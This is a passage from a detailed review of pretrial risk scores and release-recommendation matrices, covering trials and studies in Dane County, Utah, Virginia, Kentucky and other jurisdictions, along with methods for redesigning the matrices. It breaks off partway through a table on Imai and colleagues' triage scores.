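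Even with that uncertainty, the matrix alone produced clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The difference was largest for people who were not white. The matrix also made significantly more mistakes overall when the outcome was a new violent arrest. It was not significantly better at identifying people who would go on to fail. The team also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which made harsher recommendations than the judge did.

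Much of this result depends on the measure used. Suppose 6 in 100 people would be arrested for violence if released on a signature bond. The matrix recommended cash bail for about 36 in 100, so at least 30 of those recommendations would be wrong. The judge alone set cash bail for 25, so at least 19 of those decisions would be wrong. Giving everyone a signature bond would produce six mistakes. When an outcome is rare, this measure favours whoever uses cash bail least often, which in Dane County was the judge.

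Ben-Michael and colleagues partly deal with this by varying how much each mistake counts. In their data, the judge does better than the matrix when an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.6 times as heavily as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as heavily as a violent arrest. At lower weights the comparison is inconclusive. They found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the matrix was clearly better. Their measure still counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court on a signature bond, even if that person pays the bail and still misses court.

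The method also assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only by changing the bail decision. That may not hold in Dane County, because Hanson normally mentioned the PSA aloud when he announced his ruling in front of the defendant, and staff set the level of supervision according to the printout. The effect on supervision may matter little, since trials and cutoff studies have found no clear benefit from closer contact.

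The result for the matrix alone applies to the recommendations one county assigned to the matrix's cells in 2017 and 2018. It doesn't show that the scores rank people badly, because a committee could keep the scoring and recommend cash bail for fewer scores.

### Utah, where judges decided on paper

In Utah, judges were much harsher than the matrix. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first descriptive results, mainly to illustrate a new kind of score that also accounts for how people respond to a decision. The trial ran in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Defendants were assigned once and stayed in the same group for every later arrest. The analysis uses each person's first arrest during the trial, 9,855 cases in all, and excludes people with records from other states that Utah's software couldn't read.

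Utah's judges made the first decision about release without a hearing. They ruled on bail online while checking whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. They had the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer), and any criminal records they chose to look up. In roughly half of the trial, they also had the PSA and the matrix recommendation. No defence lawyer or prosecutor spoke. In Dane County, lawyers for both sides spoke at a hearing of three to seven minutes.

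The table combines Imai and colleagues' two sets of figures. "Rearrest" means an arrest or citation within two years for an offence punishable by jail. The shares in the last row are 100 minus the others.

| Matrix recommended | Judge ordered | Share of cases without PSA | Share with PSA | Rearrest without PSA | Rearrest with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROR | ROR | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
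| ROR | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Not ROR | ROR | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Not ROR | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

The first two rows together show that the matrix recommended ROR for 66 percent of people in one group and 64 percent in the other. Counting both ROR decisions, judges ordered it for 18.3 percent of people without the PSA and 23.6 percent with it. This 5.3-point increase has a margin of error of less than 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

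Nearly all of the increase came from people for whom the matrix recommended ROR. Judges who saw that recommendation ordered ROR 28 percent of the time, while judges who didn't see it ordered ROR for similar people 20 percent of the time. Where the matrix recommended something stricter, the share who got ROR rose only from 15 to 16 percent. Even when judges saw a recommendation of ROR, they set cash bail 72 percent of the time.

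The advice raised agreement between judge and matrix by about six percentage points in both places, from 42 to 48 percent in Utah and from 70 to 75.5 percent in Dane County. Its effect on how harsh decisions were depended on how the matrix compared with local practice. Utah's matrix was milder than its judges, so the advice led to less cash bail. Dane County's matrix was harsher than its commissioners, and the milder and harsher changes there cancelled out.

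The rearrest rates in the table are raw comparisons and don't establish cause and effect. Among people for whom the matrix recommended ROR, those who got cash bail were rearrested more often than those who got ROR, 14.0 percent against 9.8 percent without the PSA. Cash bail may have made rearrest more likely, or judges may have read something worrying in the officer's statement and set bail for people who really were riskier. Some people with cash bail also spent part of the two years in jail, where they couldn't be rearrested for a new offence, so their rate may be too low.

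Comparing the same row across the two groups can also mislead. The rate among people who got ROR on the matrix's recommendation was 9.8 percent without the PSA and 11.8 percent with it. But the PSA led judges to release people they would otherwise have given cash bail. These people were probably somewhat riskier than the people judges would have released anyway, so the rate could rise even if nobody's behaviour changed.

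Comparing rearrest rates between the two whole groups does use the random assignment properly. Weighting the four rates by their shares gives 16.3 percent rearrested without the PSA and 17.1 percent with it. The 0.8-point difference is within the margin of error, and the data are consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of a little over 2 points. So the PSA spared about 5 people in 100 a cash bail order with no detectable increase in rearrests, though the data don't rule one out.

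### What a trial of advice leaves untested

These trials measure the effect of giving judges a recommendation they may ignore. They don't test whether the tiers in the matrix are right, because neither trial randomly assigned similar people to Level II or Level III supervision. To learn whether a boundary is in the right place, a court would have to randomly assign people near it to one side or the other, much as Philadelphia did with its two versions of supervision in 1996. Similarly, a judge's decision to follow a recommendation for cash bail doesn't show that cash bail was necessary.

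The trials can't show why an effect on outcomes is weak. The scores might add little to what the judge already knows, or the matrix might turn good scores into poor advice. The advice might be sound, but the judge might ignore it, as Utah's judges mostly did when it was mild. Or the judge might follow it and the release conditions might not work. Each problem would need a different fix, and only the first would be a reason to drop the score.

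The people handling the comparison group's cases also knew the PSA. Dane County trained its commissioners, prosecutors and public defenders in the tool, and the same people handled cases with and without a printout. Around the same time, the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests for everyone, and began sending text reminders to people under supervision. Those changes applied to both groups. Counties that adopt the PSA usually make many other changes too, and measuring the combined effect takes a before-and-after study, since a trial of printouts can't detect it.

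More data should exist. The Dane County trial enrolled people for 30 months, and Greiner and colleagues expected to publish final results, with two years of follow-up for each person, in 2022. In late 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues were still using interim data from about 40 percent of the enrolled cases. The lab had also started three trials in another state by 2020, with assignment by person.

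### How judges read the PSA

Hanson, whose decisions make up most of the Dane County evidence, liked the tool and called it the best he had. He said he always looked first at the FTA score and any missed court dates in the past two years, then checked whether the person had another case pending, which the prosecutor didn't always know, and only then looked at the NCA score. When one of the researchers asked how he would react if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, arrests or jail time, he said he would be astonished.

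The commissioner trusted the matrix less than the scores. He suspected that its recommendations came from a debate about community standards that the county may not have had enough time to prepare for. He was also unsure about the list of violent offences, which covered laws with words like "shove" or "strike" but, he believed, left out firing a gun into a building. Even so, he expected prosecutors who departed from the recommendation to explain why, so the matrix may have influenced the lawyers' arguments as well as his own rulings. When the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one, so the printout had little effect in those cases.

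Judge Nicholas McNamara, who reviewed bail later in some Dane County cases, used the printout in a similar way. He read the two scores and the record of past failures but paid little attention to the flag or the recommendation. Few of his colleagues consulted the printout.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight judges in two other states whose courts used the PSA and a matrix. The judges, who had served for 3 to 26 years, worked through an average of about four invented cases each, modelled on real ones from an Iowa county, explaining their reasoning as they went. Eight volunteers can't represent all judges, and people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately, but the interviews show uses of the PSA that court data can't.

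Most of the judges looked first at the charge and the violence flag, then at the individual risk factors. One said a person accused of a sexual offence would probably stay in jail whatever the recommendation. Another never looked at the recommendations in court and believed the PSA was worthless in domestic violence cases, which contradicts the guidance New Orleans judges receive. Others relied more on the PSA. One accepted the score when it was a 1 or a 6 and went back to the details for anything from 3 to 5. Another followed the matrix when it was close to the judge's own view, for consistency.

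The judge who trusted extreme scores resembles Hanson, at least at the top of the scale. In Dane County, the printout had its largest effects at scores of 6, where it cut the share of signature bonds by 16 percentage points for the NCA score and 18 for the FTA score. It had less room to change decisions at the bottom of the scale, because nearly everyone there already got a signature bond.

Some judges misunderstood the scores. One objected when a person aged 20 or younger with no record received an NCA score of 2, because the person faced only one charge. The judge seems to have read the score as a count of charges, but it reflected the person's age.

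Yacoby and colleagues set out to test whether it helps to show judges how the recommendation would change if one fact were different, for example if the person had missed one court date instead of two. This ought to tell a judge how close a person is to the edge of a tier. All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical change for a real fact about the defendant. Once they understood that it was hypothetical, they ignored it because their job was to rule on the actual defendant. Giving the second four judges more training made no difference. Only one judge said that a large change in the recommendation caused by a single fact would raise questions about the tool.

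Another of the eight said that trainers had asked judges to follow the recommendations because officials were trying to assess how well the PSA worked. Arnold Ventures says judges are free to depart from them. If judges in a trial were asked to follow the recommendations, the trial would measure obedience to the matrix as well as the usefulness of its advice, and the effect on decisions would probably shrink once the study ended.

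## What changed when jurisdictions adopted scores and matrices

When a jurisdiction adopts a score and a matrix, it introduces new training and supervision rules along with advice to judges, and judges have time to return to their old habits. Virginia came closest to randomising the advice, training and supervision rules together. Kentucky first gave judges a recommendation they could override and later adopted a rule that bypassed them.

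### Virginia's grid

Virginia's pretrial officers, who advise judges on release, already had a risk score, the VPRAI. It gave one point each for a felony charge, a pending charge, a criminal record, two or more violent convictions, less than a year at the same address, no steady work or caregiving role, and a history of drug abuse. Two or more missed court dates added two points. But officers had no guidance on what to recommend for a given score, and many agencies supervised everyone the same way.

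In 2011 Marie VanNostrand, who had designed the score and would soon co-design the PSA, worked with two colleagues on a grid called the Praxis. The February 2013 version below comes from *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015). "Release" means release on recognizance or an unsecured bond with no supervision. A Roman numeral means the same release with that level of supervision, and "No" means the officer should not recommend release.

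| Score | Traffic | Minor non-violent | Theft or fraud | Drink or drug driving | Drugs | Missed court | Firearm | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release | I | II | II |
| 2 | Release | Release | I | I | I | II | III | III |
| 3 | I | I | II | II | II | III | No | No |
| 4 | I | I | II | III | III | No | No | No |
| 5–9 | II | II | III | No | No | No | No | No |

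Level I required one meeting and one phone call or similar contact a month. Level II required one of each every two weeks, and Level III required a meeting every week. At all three levels, staff sent reminders and checked for new arrests before each court date.

The grid is strictest with people charged with violence, but the study's figures don't support the idea that they are more likely to fail on release. Among 14,382 people under supervision, 9 percent of those charged with violence missed court, had a new arrest or broke their release conditions, compared with 23 percent of those charged with drug offenses and 21 percent of those charged with theft or fraud. Judges may have released only the safest people accused of violence, which would lower that group's rate. A committee could still justify the strictness by the harm a failure might cause.

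### A trial across 29 agencies

Danner and colleagues randomly assigned Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One got the Praxis, one got training in supervision techniques (STEPS), one got both, and one got neither. The Praxis agencies also received staff training, events for judges and other local officials, quarterly visits and monthly check-ins. Full implementation lasted a year from July 2013, and the researchers followed cases until December 2014.

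The next table compares all agencies that used the grid with all that did not. The supervision rows cover people whom the grid would have placed at one of the three levels.

| Measure | Without the grid | With the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recommended recognizance or an unsecured bond | 23.9% | 37.6% |
| Judges ordered it at the first appearance | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Staff assigned supervision Level I | 3.5% | 21.5% |
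| Staff assigned supervision Level II | 69.4% | 30.0% |
| Staff assigned supervision Level III | 26.9% | 48.0% |

Officers followed the grid in 80 percent of the cases it covered. In 19 percent they advised against a release that the grid recommended, and in fewer than 1 percent they advised release when the grid recommended against it.

Release orders rose by 5.6 percentage points in Virginia, close to the 5.3 points that the PSA and its matrix added in Utah. Judges in both states moved towards the milder recommendations but usually did not follow them. Even in the Virginia agencies with the grid, only one in seven people got recognizance or an unsecured bond at their first appearance.

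Officers with the grid recommended release about 1.6 times as often, and judges granted it about 1.6 times as often, according to the percentages in the study's table. Danner and colleagues write that officers were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release and that judges granted it 1.9 times more often, but those figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in percentages. They also write that judges were 8.8 times more likely to release someone when the officer recommended it. That figure is inflated in the same way: judges released about 29 percent of people when the officer recommended it and 4 percent when the officer did not. Some of that gap would exist even if recommendations had no influence on judges, because officers and judges look at the same record.

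The grid also changed supervision. Staff working without it put most people at Level II whatever their score. When staff used the grid, many more people had only one meeting a month, but the share with weekly meetings rose from about a quarter to nearly half. That increase is hard to defend under the least-restrictive rule, because there is little evidence that more frequent meetings get people to court.

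### Did the grid reduce missed court dates?

The odds of missing court were 21 percent lower in the agencies with the grid, and those of a new arrest were 20 percent lower, after adjustment for score, charge, age, race, sex and time under supervision. There was no difference in technical violations (broken release conditions).

The gain is small in absolute terms because only 4 percent of supervised people missed court. If 4.4 of every 100 people missed court without the grid, about 3.5 would do so with it. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015), which helped pay for the study, wrote that defendants were 30 percent less likely to miss court or be rearrested. It seems to have turned the study's phrase "1.3 times less likely" into 30 percent.

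The bigger problem is that the researchers randomised 29 agencies but analysed the data as if they had randomised each case separately. Cases in one agency's area share the same judges, court schedules and local police, so 500 cases from one agency contain much less information than 500 from across the state. If differences between agencies account for only 1 percent of the variation in missed court appearances, and each agency has about 500 cases, the correct margins of error would be about 2.4 times the published ones. Neither the fall in missed appearances nor the fall in arrests would then be statistically significant. The changes in officers' and judges' decisions would still be significant after that correction, although differences between local judges probably account for more than 1 percent of the variation in those decisions.

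The two groups of supervised people also differed from the start, because the grid recommended no supervision for many people with low scores and minor charges. Adjusting for score and charge accounts for some of this difference.

STEPS had no detectable effect by itself. In one analysis, 1.8 percent of people missed court when their officers reported using the techniques at least five times, compared with 4.1 percent when officers had no training or reported no use. But good attendance may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, because officers have more chances to use the techniques with people who come to every meeting.

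VanNostrand was evaluating a grid she had helped design, for a score she had designed. The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance and Virginia's criminal justice department also paid for the work. In October 2015 the foundation announced that it was launching the PSA in dozens of places and called the Virginia results "powerful and clear." The PSA's matrix at the time, the DMF, was a different grid with a different score, so the Virginia trial could only be indirect evidence for it.

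### The 2016 rebuild

Danner and VanNostrand then used the supervised cases to rebuild both the score and the grid. *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018) describes the result for the state's criminal justice department. The new score runs from 0 to 14. It drops the question about how long a defendant has lived at an address, adds points for being on probation or similar supervision, and weights each factor roughly by its odds ratio. A felony drug, theft or fraud charge, with an odds ratio of 2.1, adds three points.

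The new grid has six risk levels and five charge groups. The table shows three of those groups beside the failure rates in the data. "Monitoring" means only court reminders and checks for new arrests.

| Points | Missed court | New arrest | Technical violation | Non-violent misdemeanour | Non-violent felony | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.7% | No supervision | No supervision | Level II |
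| 3–4 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% | No supervision | Monitoring | Level III |
| 5–6 | 4.1% | 5.4% | 8.6% | Monitoring | Level I | Detain |
| 7–8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 12.9% | Level I | Level II | Detain |
| 9–10 | 7.3% | 9.6% | 18.9% | Level II | Level III | Detain |
| 11–14 | 8.6% | 14.2% | 24.1% | Detain | Detain | Detain |

Supervision became lighter for many people, and the revised Levels I and II no longer list the extra phone contacts. For people with the highest scores, however, the grid recommends detention even for a non-violent misdemeanour. Among supervised people with 11 points or more, 91 percent missed no court dates and 86 percent had no new arrests.

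Technical violations are the most common failure at every level, and they depend partly on supervision, because closer supervision adds rules to break. About half the agencies were using the first grid when they produced these data, so people with high scores tended to have the strictest supervision. A score fitted to those failures will partly reproduce the first grid's supervision assignments.

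### Kentucky's recommendation and how it faded

Kentucky passed House Bill 463 in 2011. According to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a slide deck on the reform, starting that June the law required judges to consider risk scores, which had been optional, and made release without upfront payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason.

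In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase was gone. The Intercept (2020) reported both results from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The rise had been larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk, which was the law's aim.

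Judges ordered money bail less often, but the number of people in jail did not fall much. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the reforms had little or no impact on incarceration, though the Virginia part concerns the sentencing of convicted people. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but judges varied enormously in how they used the recommendations. Replacing a $300 bail with an unsecured bond does little to shorten the jail stay of someone who would have paid the $300 the same afternoon.

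Stevenson's results also suggest that one year may be too short to tell whether an effect lasts. Virginia's trial ran in full for one year, and the published Dane County results cover the first year of enrolment, so an effect that halves within five years could look permanent in either study.

Evidence from Kentucky also helps to separate the influence of a score from that of a recommendation, which the Dane County trial could not do because its printout contained both. The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations judges received changed but the predictions did not. The new recommendations themselves affected bail decisions. So a committee that redraws a matrix can change judges' decisions without changing the score, at least for a while.

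### Automatic release

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky's counties introduced a programme that released people on recognizance without a judge's decision if they had a low enough PSA score and were charged only with certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Common examples were shoplifting, driving without a licence and disorderly conduct.

The cutoff applied to the sum of the FTA and NCA scores, a combination the PSA's rules now forbid. People with a total below 8 out of 12 qualified. The hypothetical 22-year-old, with scores of 4 and 5, would total 9 and not qualify. Without the pending charge, the scores would be 4 and 3, for a total of 7, and the person could be released automatically if the current charge was on the list.

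*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) measured the programme's effects in 99 counties, using nearly 137,000 cases. It compared the change in outcomes among eligible people with the change among ineligible people in the same county. For example, if missed court dates rose from 10 to 15 in every 100 among eligible people, and from 20 to 22 among ineligible people, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The estimate is valid only if outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Outcomes in the two groups had moved together before the programme began, and Albright found no sign that it changed the number of arrests, or that police or pretrial staff altered charges or scores to make people eligible or ineligible.

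| Outcome for eligible people | Before the programme | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in detention | 48.9 hours | −43% |
| Missed court | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| New arrest | 8.4% | +0.7 points (not significant) |

The first row shows that the earlier recommendation had achieved little. Three to five years after Kentucky told judges to avoid money bail for most people with low or moderate scores, judges ordered recognizance for only a fifth of this low-level group and money bail for a third.

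Release without a judge clearly increased missed court dates and may have modestly increased new arrests, for which the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Albright estimates 26 fewer days of detention, across everyone eligible, for each additional missed court date. Albright also roughly estimates that the state saved about $330,000 a year on jail and spent about $216,000 on extra hearings. The hearing cost is probably too high, since some minor cases can end without the defendant present.

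The increase came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have had money bail. Albright could separate them from people who would have had unsecured bonds because some counties had relied mostly on money bail before the programme and others on unsecured bonds. Compared with an unsecured bond, automatic release made very little difference to missed court or arrests. Compared with money bail, it raised the share of people who missed court by about 12 percentage points and the share rearrested by 4.6 points, though the arrest result is significant in only some versions of the analysis. Nearly half of the people spared money bail got out within a day when they otherwise would not have, even though their bail would typically have been only a few hundred dollars.

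The people judges were already releasing on recognizance were about half as likely to miss court as those the programme added, so judges had not been choosing at random. A county that makes release automatic for its lowest tier should therefore expect some more missed court dates, and it could sensibly spend the savings on reminders for everyone in that tier. The study did not test reminders, so their effect alongside automatic release is unknown.

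Albright's design works because one thing changed, on a known date, for one group and not for another. Few adoptions are as tidy.

### Mecklenburg County and New Jersey

In its October 2015 announcement, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation credited the PSA with early successes. It said the jail population in Charlotte, the main city of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had dropped 20 percent since the city "began working towards implementation of the tool" in spring 2014, and that the PSA had helped Kentucky's judges reduce both crime and jail populations.

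The 20 percent decline in Charlotte's jail population is measured from when officials began preparing to use the PSA, so it includes months when no judge had a PSA score. Jail populations also depend on how many people police arrest, how fast courts close cases and how many people are serving short sentences, and any of these could have caused the decline. To attribute it to the PSA, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without the tool, and the total jail population doesn't show that.

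The same problem arises on a larger scale in New Jersey. In January 2017 the state introduced the PSA and a matrix along with a new power to detain people after a hearing, a sharp move away from money bail, statewide pretrial supervision and deadlines for bringing detained people to trial. If the jail population then fell, judges could have released more people because of the matrix, the law discouraging bail or the new supervision, and the deadlines could have shortened cases. Every county changed at once, so no part of the state had the matrix without the other reforms.

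The mix of defendants can also change. If police respond to a reform by writing more citations for minor offences, the defendants who still reach a judge will face more serious charges. A before-and-after comparison of release rates could then show no effect even if the matrix made judges more lenient.

The evidence from Lucas County, Ohio, has the same weakness. A 2020 comparison of jail bookings before and after the county adopted the PSA found that rates of missed court, new arrests and new violent arrests all fell. Those rates could have fallen because the tool led judges to detain more of the riskier people, or because local crime dropped or courts changed how they issued warrants around the same time.

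Studies with more modest designs have mixed results. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) summarises two. In an Indiana study, people who had a risk assessment were more likely to be released without financial conditions than people in the same year who did not have one. In a large southeastern court district that adopted Virginia's score, time in detention did not fall and release without financial conditions did not rise. Judges there agreed with the recommendation in fewer than half of cases, and when they departed from it, they were usually stricter.

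### Following the matrix and departing from it

In Bechtel and colleagues' study of 8,486 people booked into jail in a large southeastern county in 2017 and 2018, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 53 percent of the time. A survey of judges and other court officials in 30 PSA jurisdictions might suggest a much higher rate, since 80 percent of the judges said the tool always or often informed their decisions.

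Judges were more lenient than pretrial staff, which is unusual. Staff recommended detention for 78 percent of people, and judges detained 39 percent. Judges agreed with 81 percent of staff's release recommendations but released 55 percent of the people staff recommended detaining.

Bechtel and colleagues note that the county's matrix did not recommend detention. Pretrial staff added that recommendation themselves for 52 percent of people with an FTA score of 1 and 53 percent of those with an NCA score of 1. The study therefore mostly measured whether judges agreed with staff, who were much stricter than the scores, although it describes its subject as adherence to the PSA and its matrix.

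The outcome figures cover the 1,575 people whom judges released and whose cases had closed.

| Outcome | Judge followed the recommendation (408 people) | Judge departed from it (1,167 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| New arrest | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| New violent arrest | 2.7% | 6.1% |

Everyone in this table was released, so staff had recommended release in the cases where the judge followed the recommendation and detention in the cases where the judge departed from it. The columns therefore compare people whom staff considered safe with people whom they considered risky. The gap in arrests suggests that staff could tell the two groups apart to some extent. It doesn't measure the effect of following their recommendations, so it doesn't show that judges should follow them.

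Before adjustment, the differences in new arrests and new violent arrests were statistically significant, but the difference in missed court dates was not. After Bechtel and colleagues adjusted for the PSA scores, the violence flag, age, sex and race, none of the three was significant. The adjusted odds of a new arrest were still a third higher when the judge departed from the recommendation, with a wide margin of error. Adjustment cannot settle the question, because staff and judges may have acted on information that is not in the data.

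Half of the 8,486 cases were still open, which also makes the failure rates look lower than they are, because people in the slowest cases have the most chances to fail.

Testing a recommendation would require comparing similar people who all received it, where the court followed it in some cases and not in others. Even that comparison is incomplete for detention recommendations, because people in jail can't miss court.

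### Race and the final decision

Judges can treat Black and white people differently even when a risk score predicts equally well for both. Kentucky's 2011 law is the usual example. After it took effect, judges released Black defendants at moderate risk less often than white defendants at the same risk level, according to the Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*. This difference was possible because judges had discretion to override the default. However, the moderate level is broad, so some of the gap could reflect differences in defendants' charges or records.

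In the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, staff recommended detention for 80 percent of people of colour and 66 percent of white people. Judges detained 42 percent and 28 percent, respectively, so the gap remained 14 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for scores and charges, judges were about equally likely to override staff recommendations for both groups, in either direction. Any unfairness in the recommendations would therefore have carried over into judges' decisions.

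The analysis of Virginia's trial didn't test whether the racial gap in release was smaller where officers used the grid. It estimated a single difference between white and non-white defendants across all the agencies. Non-white defendants had slightly lower odds of release, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Automatic release in Kentucky had the clearest effect. Among eligible people, the gap between Black and white defendants in the use of money bail shrank from 10 percentage points to 2, and the gap in release shrank from 5.6 points to 1.2. The gaps for ineligible people barely changed. Unemployed people's disadvantage in release also fell, from 12 points to 3.5.

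The gaps changed much less for defendants as a whole, because only about a fifth of cases qualified. White defendants were also slightly more likely to qualify than Black defendants, at 21.5 percent versus 19.1 percent. Part of this difference came from the PSA score requirement, which 75.5 percent of white and 73.7 percent of Black defendants met, but more came from the list of eligible charges.

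## Using outcome data to redesign a matrix

Kentucky officials set the cutoff for the state's automatic release programme at a combined PSA score below 8. They could not have determined from the scores alone whether 7 or 9 would have been better, because that depends on how automatic release affects people near the cutoff and on how much a missed court date matters compared with a night in jail. Researchers have tried to account for both when designing release rules, using data from the Dane County and Utah trials and from a large county jail.

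### Why a risk score cannot place a cutoff

Suppose two people each have a 30 percent chance of missing court without supervision. One forgets dates, and monthly meetings with pretrial staff would cut the chance to 15 percent. The other can't get time off work, and the meetings would make no difference. To decide whom to supervise, a committee has to measure missed court dates and supervision on the same scale. Say it counts a missed date as a loss of 100 points and supervision as a loss of 10, including both staff time and the burden on the person.

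| Person | Expected cost without supervision | Expected cost with supervision | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets dates | 30 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Supervise |
| Can't leave work | 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Don't supervise |

If the two people have the same scores and charge, the matrix puts them in the same tier, which must be wrong for one of them. If the committee instead decides that supervision is justified only when it lowers the risk of missing court by more than 20 points, neither person should get it. With a 10-point threshold, someone whose risk would fall from 20 percent to 5 with meetings should be supervised, even though that person is less likely to miss court than the worker.

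Supervision is worth ordering when the reduction it produces in the risk of a missed court date, multiplied by the cost of a missed date, is greater than the cost of supervision. A risk score estimates only the risk before supervision, not how much supervision would reduce it.

The score would be a good guide to who should be supervised if supervision cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the people with the highest risk would gain the most. The cutoff would still depend on the size of the effect. Given the costs above, supervision that cut risk by one-fifth would be justified only for people whose risk was over 50 percent, compared with 25 percent if it cut risk by two-fifths. Studies of stricter supervision have found no clear effect on court appearance, and if the effect is zero, the stricter tier is not justified at any score.

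### The gap in a fixed matrix's data

A county that has used a matrix for years has many outcomes on file, but they all come from one set of recommendations. Dane County's matrix recommended a signature bond when the FTA and NCA scores were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, certain serious violent charges or an extradition. Nobody with an FTA score of 5 was therefore recommended for a signature bond, so the county can't learn from its records what that recommendation would have done. The county's trial didn't fill this gap, because it never changed the matrix's recommendations.

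The usual statistical methods for improving a rule need some similar people to have received different recommendations. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for rules that always give the same recommendation to people with the same inputs. Where a proposed rule agrees with the existing one, the method uses the recorded outcomes. Where they differ, it calculates the range of results consistent with both the data and a stated assumption, and uses the worst result in that range. It then chooses the rule that does best under these worst-case results. The existing rule is always one of the candidates, so the method keeps it unless another rule would do at least as well in the worst case.

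In an invented example, the violence flag appears at 4 or more points. Among unflagged people, 5 percent of those with 2 points and 6 percent of those with 3 points are arrested for violence. If researchers assume that each extra point changes the rate without a flag by at most 1 percentage point, that rate would be between 5 and 7 percent at 4 points and between 4 and 8 percent at 5 points.

If 7.5 percent of flagged people with 4 points are arrested for violence, removing their flags would do no harm even in the worst case. If the rate among flagged people with 5 points is 7 percent, removing their flags could raise it to 8 percent, so a cautious committee would keep the flags. But a flag also makes cash bail more likely, so another committee might accept the possibility of one more arrest to spare 100 people a flag.

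The actual analysis applied this reasoning to the difference between cases with and without the printout and widened the ranges to allow for chance. Its guarantee holds only if the assumption about how much one point can matter is correct. Assuming a smaller maximum effect per point lets researchers change more of the rule with less evidence.

### What the method would change in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the trial's 1,891 first arrests, 109 of which were followed by a new arrest for violence. In the results below, from their February 2022 draft, the guarantee has up to about a one-in-five chance of failing.

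| Part of the system | Cost given to an arrest for violence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flag cutoff | Between 1 and 11 times the cost of a flag | Raise the cutoff from 4 points to 6 |
| Flag cutoff | 11 times or more | Keep it at 4 |
| Points behind the flag | Same as a flag | Give no points for prior violent convictions |
| Points behind the flag | Between 1 and 5 times the cost of a flag | Give fewer points for them |
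| Points behind the flag | 5 times or more | Keep the current points |
| Matrix cells | More than a recommendation for cash bail | Keep the current cells |

Raising the cutoff to 6 would remove 95 percent of the flags, reducing the share of flagged cases from about 16 percent to less than 1 percent.

A flag does harm mainly by making cash bail more likely. In the trial, people with a flag got cash bail 14 percentage points more often when the commissioner had the printout. Even if the flag caused all of that difference, 11 flags would lead to only about one and a half extra cash bail orders. On this rough estimate, the new cutoff makes sense only for a committee that considers an arrest for violence less than about one and a half times as bad as a cash bail order. Most committees would probably consider it worse than that.

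The team also ran a version that applied the penalty to the commissioner's decision to set cash bail instead of to the flag. In that version, they found no change to the points that met their safety standard, because the printout's effects on decisions and behaviour were too small and uncertain.

The matrix was even harder to improve. The analysis covered the 1,544 cases in which the matrix determined the recommendation, and assumed that a recommendation's effect was the sum of one part that depended on the FTA score and another that depended on the NCA score. Nobody with a 5 or 6 on either scale had received a signature bond recommendation, so the data gave no basis for making those cells more lenient. The only open question was whether to make recommendations harsher in six of the lenient cells, those with FTA scores of 2 to 4 and NCA scores of 3 or 4.

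If the researchers ignored chance error, these cells switched to cash bail as violence was given more weight. Once they allowed for any chance error, the cells stayed as they were. These cells had little data, with only three cash bail recommendations at an NCA score of 3 and two at an FTA score of 2. The matrix changed a great deal only when the researchers counted an arrest for violence as no worse than a recommendation for cash bail. It then recommended a signature bond for nearly everyone, because even a certain arrest would be no worse than the bail.

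The analysis counted only arrests for violence, not missed court dates, although ensuring court appearance is the main legal purpose of bail in Wisconsin. "Safe" means no worse on average, so a new rule could pass the test and still be worse for some group of defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues expect the method to work best for rules that add up several facts and compare the total with a cutoff. The violence flag is such a rule, so people with the same prior record can get different flags depending on their other facts. The matrix, however, recommends cash bail whenever either score is high enough, so every cell in some rows and columns has the same recommendation, which leaves nothing to compare.

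### Triage scores and the four groups

In a June 2026 paper, Imai and colleagues address the problem that two people with the same risk may respond differently to the same bail decision. They divide defendants into four groups according to whether each person would be rearrested if released without cash bail and whether they would be rearrested if given cash bail.

| Group | Released without cash bail | Given cash bail |
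|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest |
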